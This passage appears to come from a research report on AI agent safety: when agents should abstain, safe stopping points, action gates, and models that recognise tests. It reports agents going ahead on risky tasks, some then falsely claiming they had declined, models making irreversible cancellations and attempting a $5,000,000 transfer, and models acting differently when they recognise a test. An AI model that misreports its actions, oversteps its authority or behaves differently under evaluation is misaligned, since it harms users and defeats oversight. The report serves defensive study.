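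The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but abstained on only 59% of those they should not have. They were hardly more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report. On the tasks that called for abstention, the agents behaved as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
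|---|---|
| Held back and declined or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back without explaining that it had done so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

One task involved cancelling a flight and booking another, with contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before they detected the contradiction. This is a late trigger, because asking the user for clarification at that point doesn't restore the old booking.

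In the tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the sign to the agent, so more information would often not have helped.

An agent can stop safely only at certain points in a task. If it takes £100 from one account and stops before paying it into another, the money is missing from both. If it renames a function in 25 of the 40 files that use it, the program no longer runs. A recovery set for an agent would contain only the states in which it can leave the task unfinished without harm.

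Designers can often arrange a task so that it stays within such a set. If the agent books the new flight before it cancels the old one, the traveller always has a seat and may briefly have two. A database can make both halves of a transfer take effect together or not at all. A coding agent can work on a copy of the files and replace the originals only after the program passes its tests.

(A broken connection adds a complication, because the agent may not know whether a payment went through. If it tries again, it may pay twice. Payment systems can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and ignoring repeats.)

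Some actions cannot be undone, so the system has to check them before they take effect. An agent can send a correction after an email, for example, but the recipient may already have read the original. In one test, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A spending limit in the payment program, like the exact checks of Zhou and colleagues, would have blocked the transfer regardless of the model's confidence. The certified gates of Delattre and colleagues are an option for requests that no written rule covers, but they block many safe actions.

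In the *AgentAbstain* environments, only 176 of the 541 tools change anything, so a gate could let calls to the other 365 through unchecked. Asking a person to confirm every change would still interrupt about half the tasks at least once. Liu and colleagues describe a more selective gate proposed by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. It blocks a tool call when the agent lacks a clear instruction, a necessary check or the authority to act, then asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands the task to a person. This still depends on correctly detecting when one of those three requirements is missing.

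### When a model recognises a test

Passed tests are evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. A language model may recognise from the text that it is in a test and act differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using only the model's internal activations, with an AUROC above 0.7. In a case the paper cites, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

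*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Finding a difference inside the model with a classifier doesn't show that the difference affects the model's behaviour. A model that never mentions tests may also still behave differently in them.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed results from experiments on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being in a test and found that this changed how often models acted covertly. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activations and found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found at most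 small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

A statistical bound on an agent's failure rate is weaker if the agent can recognise even some of the tests. Suppose an agent passes 299 random tests, which would normally show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. If it recognises 60% of the tests as tests and never fails those, only about 120 of the passes are evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 2.5%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Testers don't usually know this percentage, so they can't simply correct for it.

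A threshold in ordinary code works the same way whether or not the model recognises a test, so a proof of the switching claim still holds. Test recognition is a greater risk to the detection claim, because the model produces the answer and, with P(True), the score as well. Testers can reduce this risk by using records of real tasks, or by running the gate during normal use without acting on its decisions and checking a random sample of the answers it would have accepted.
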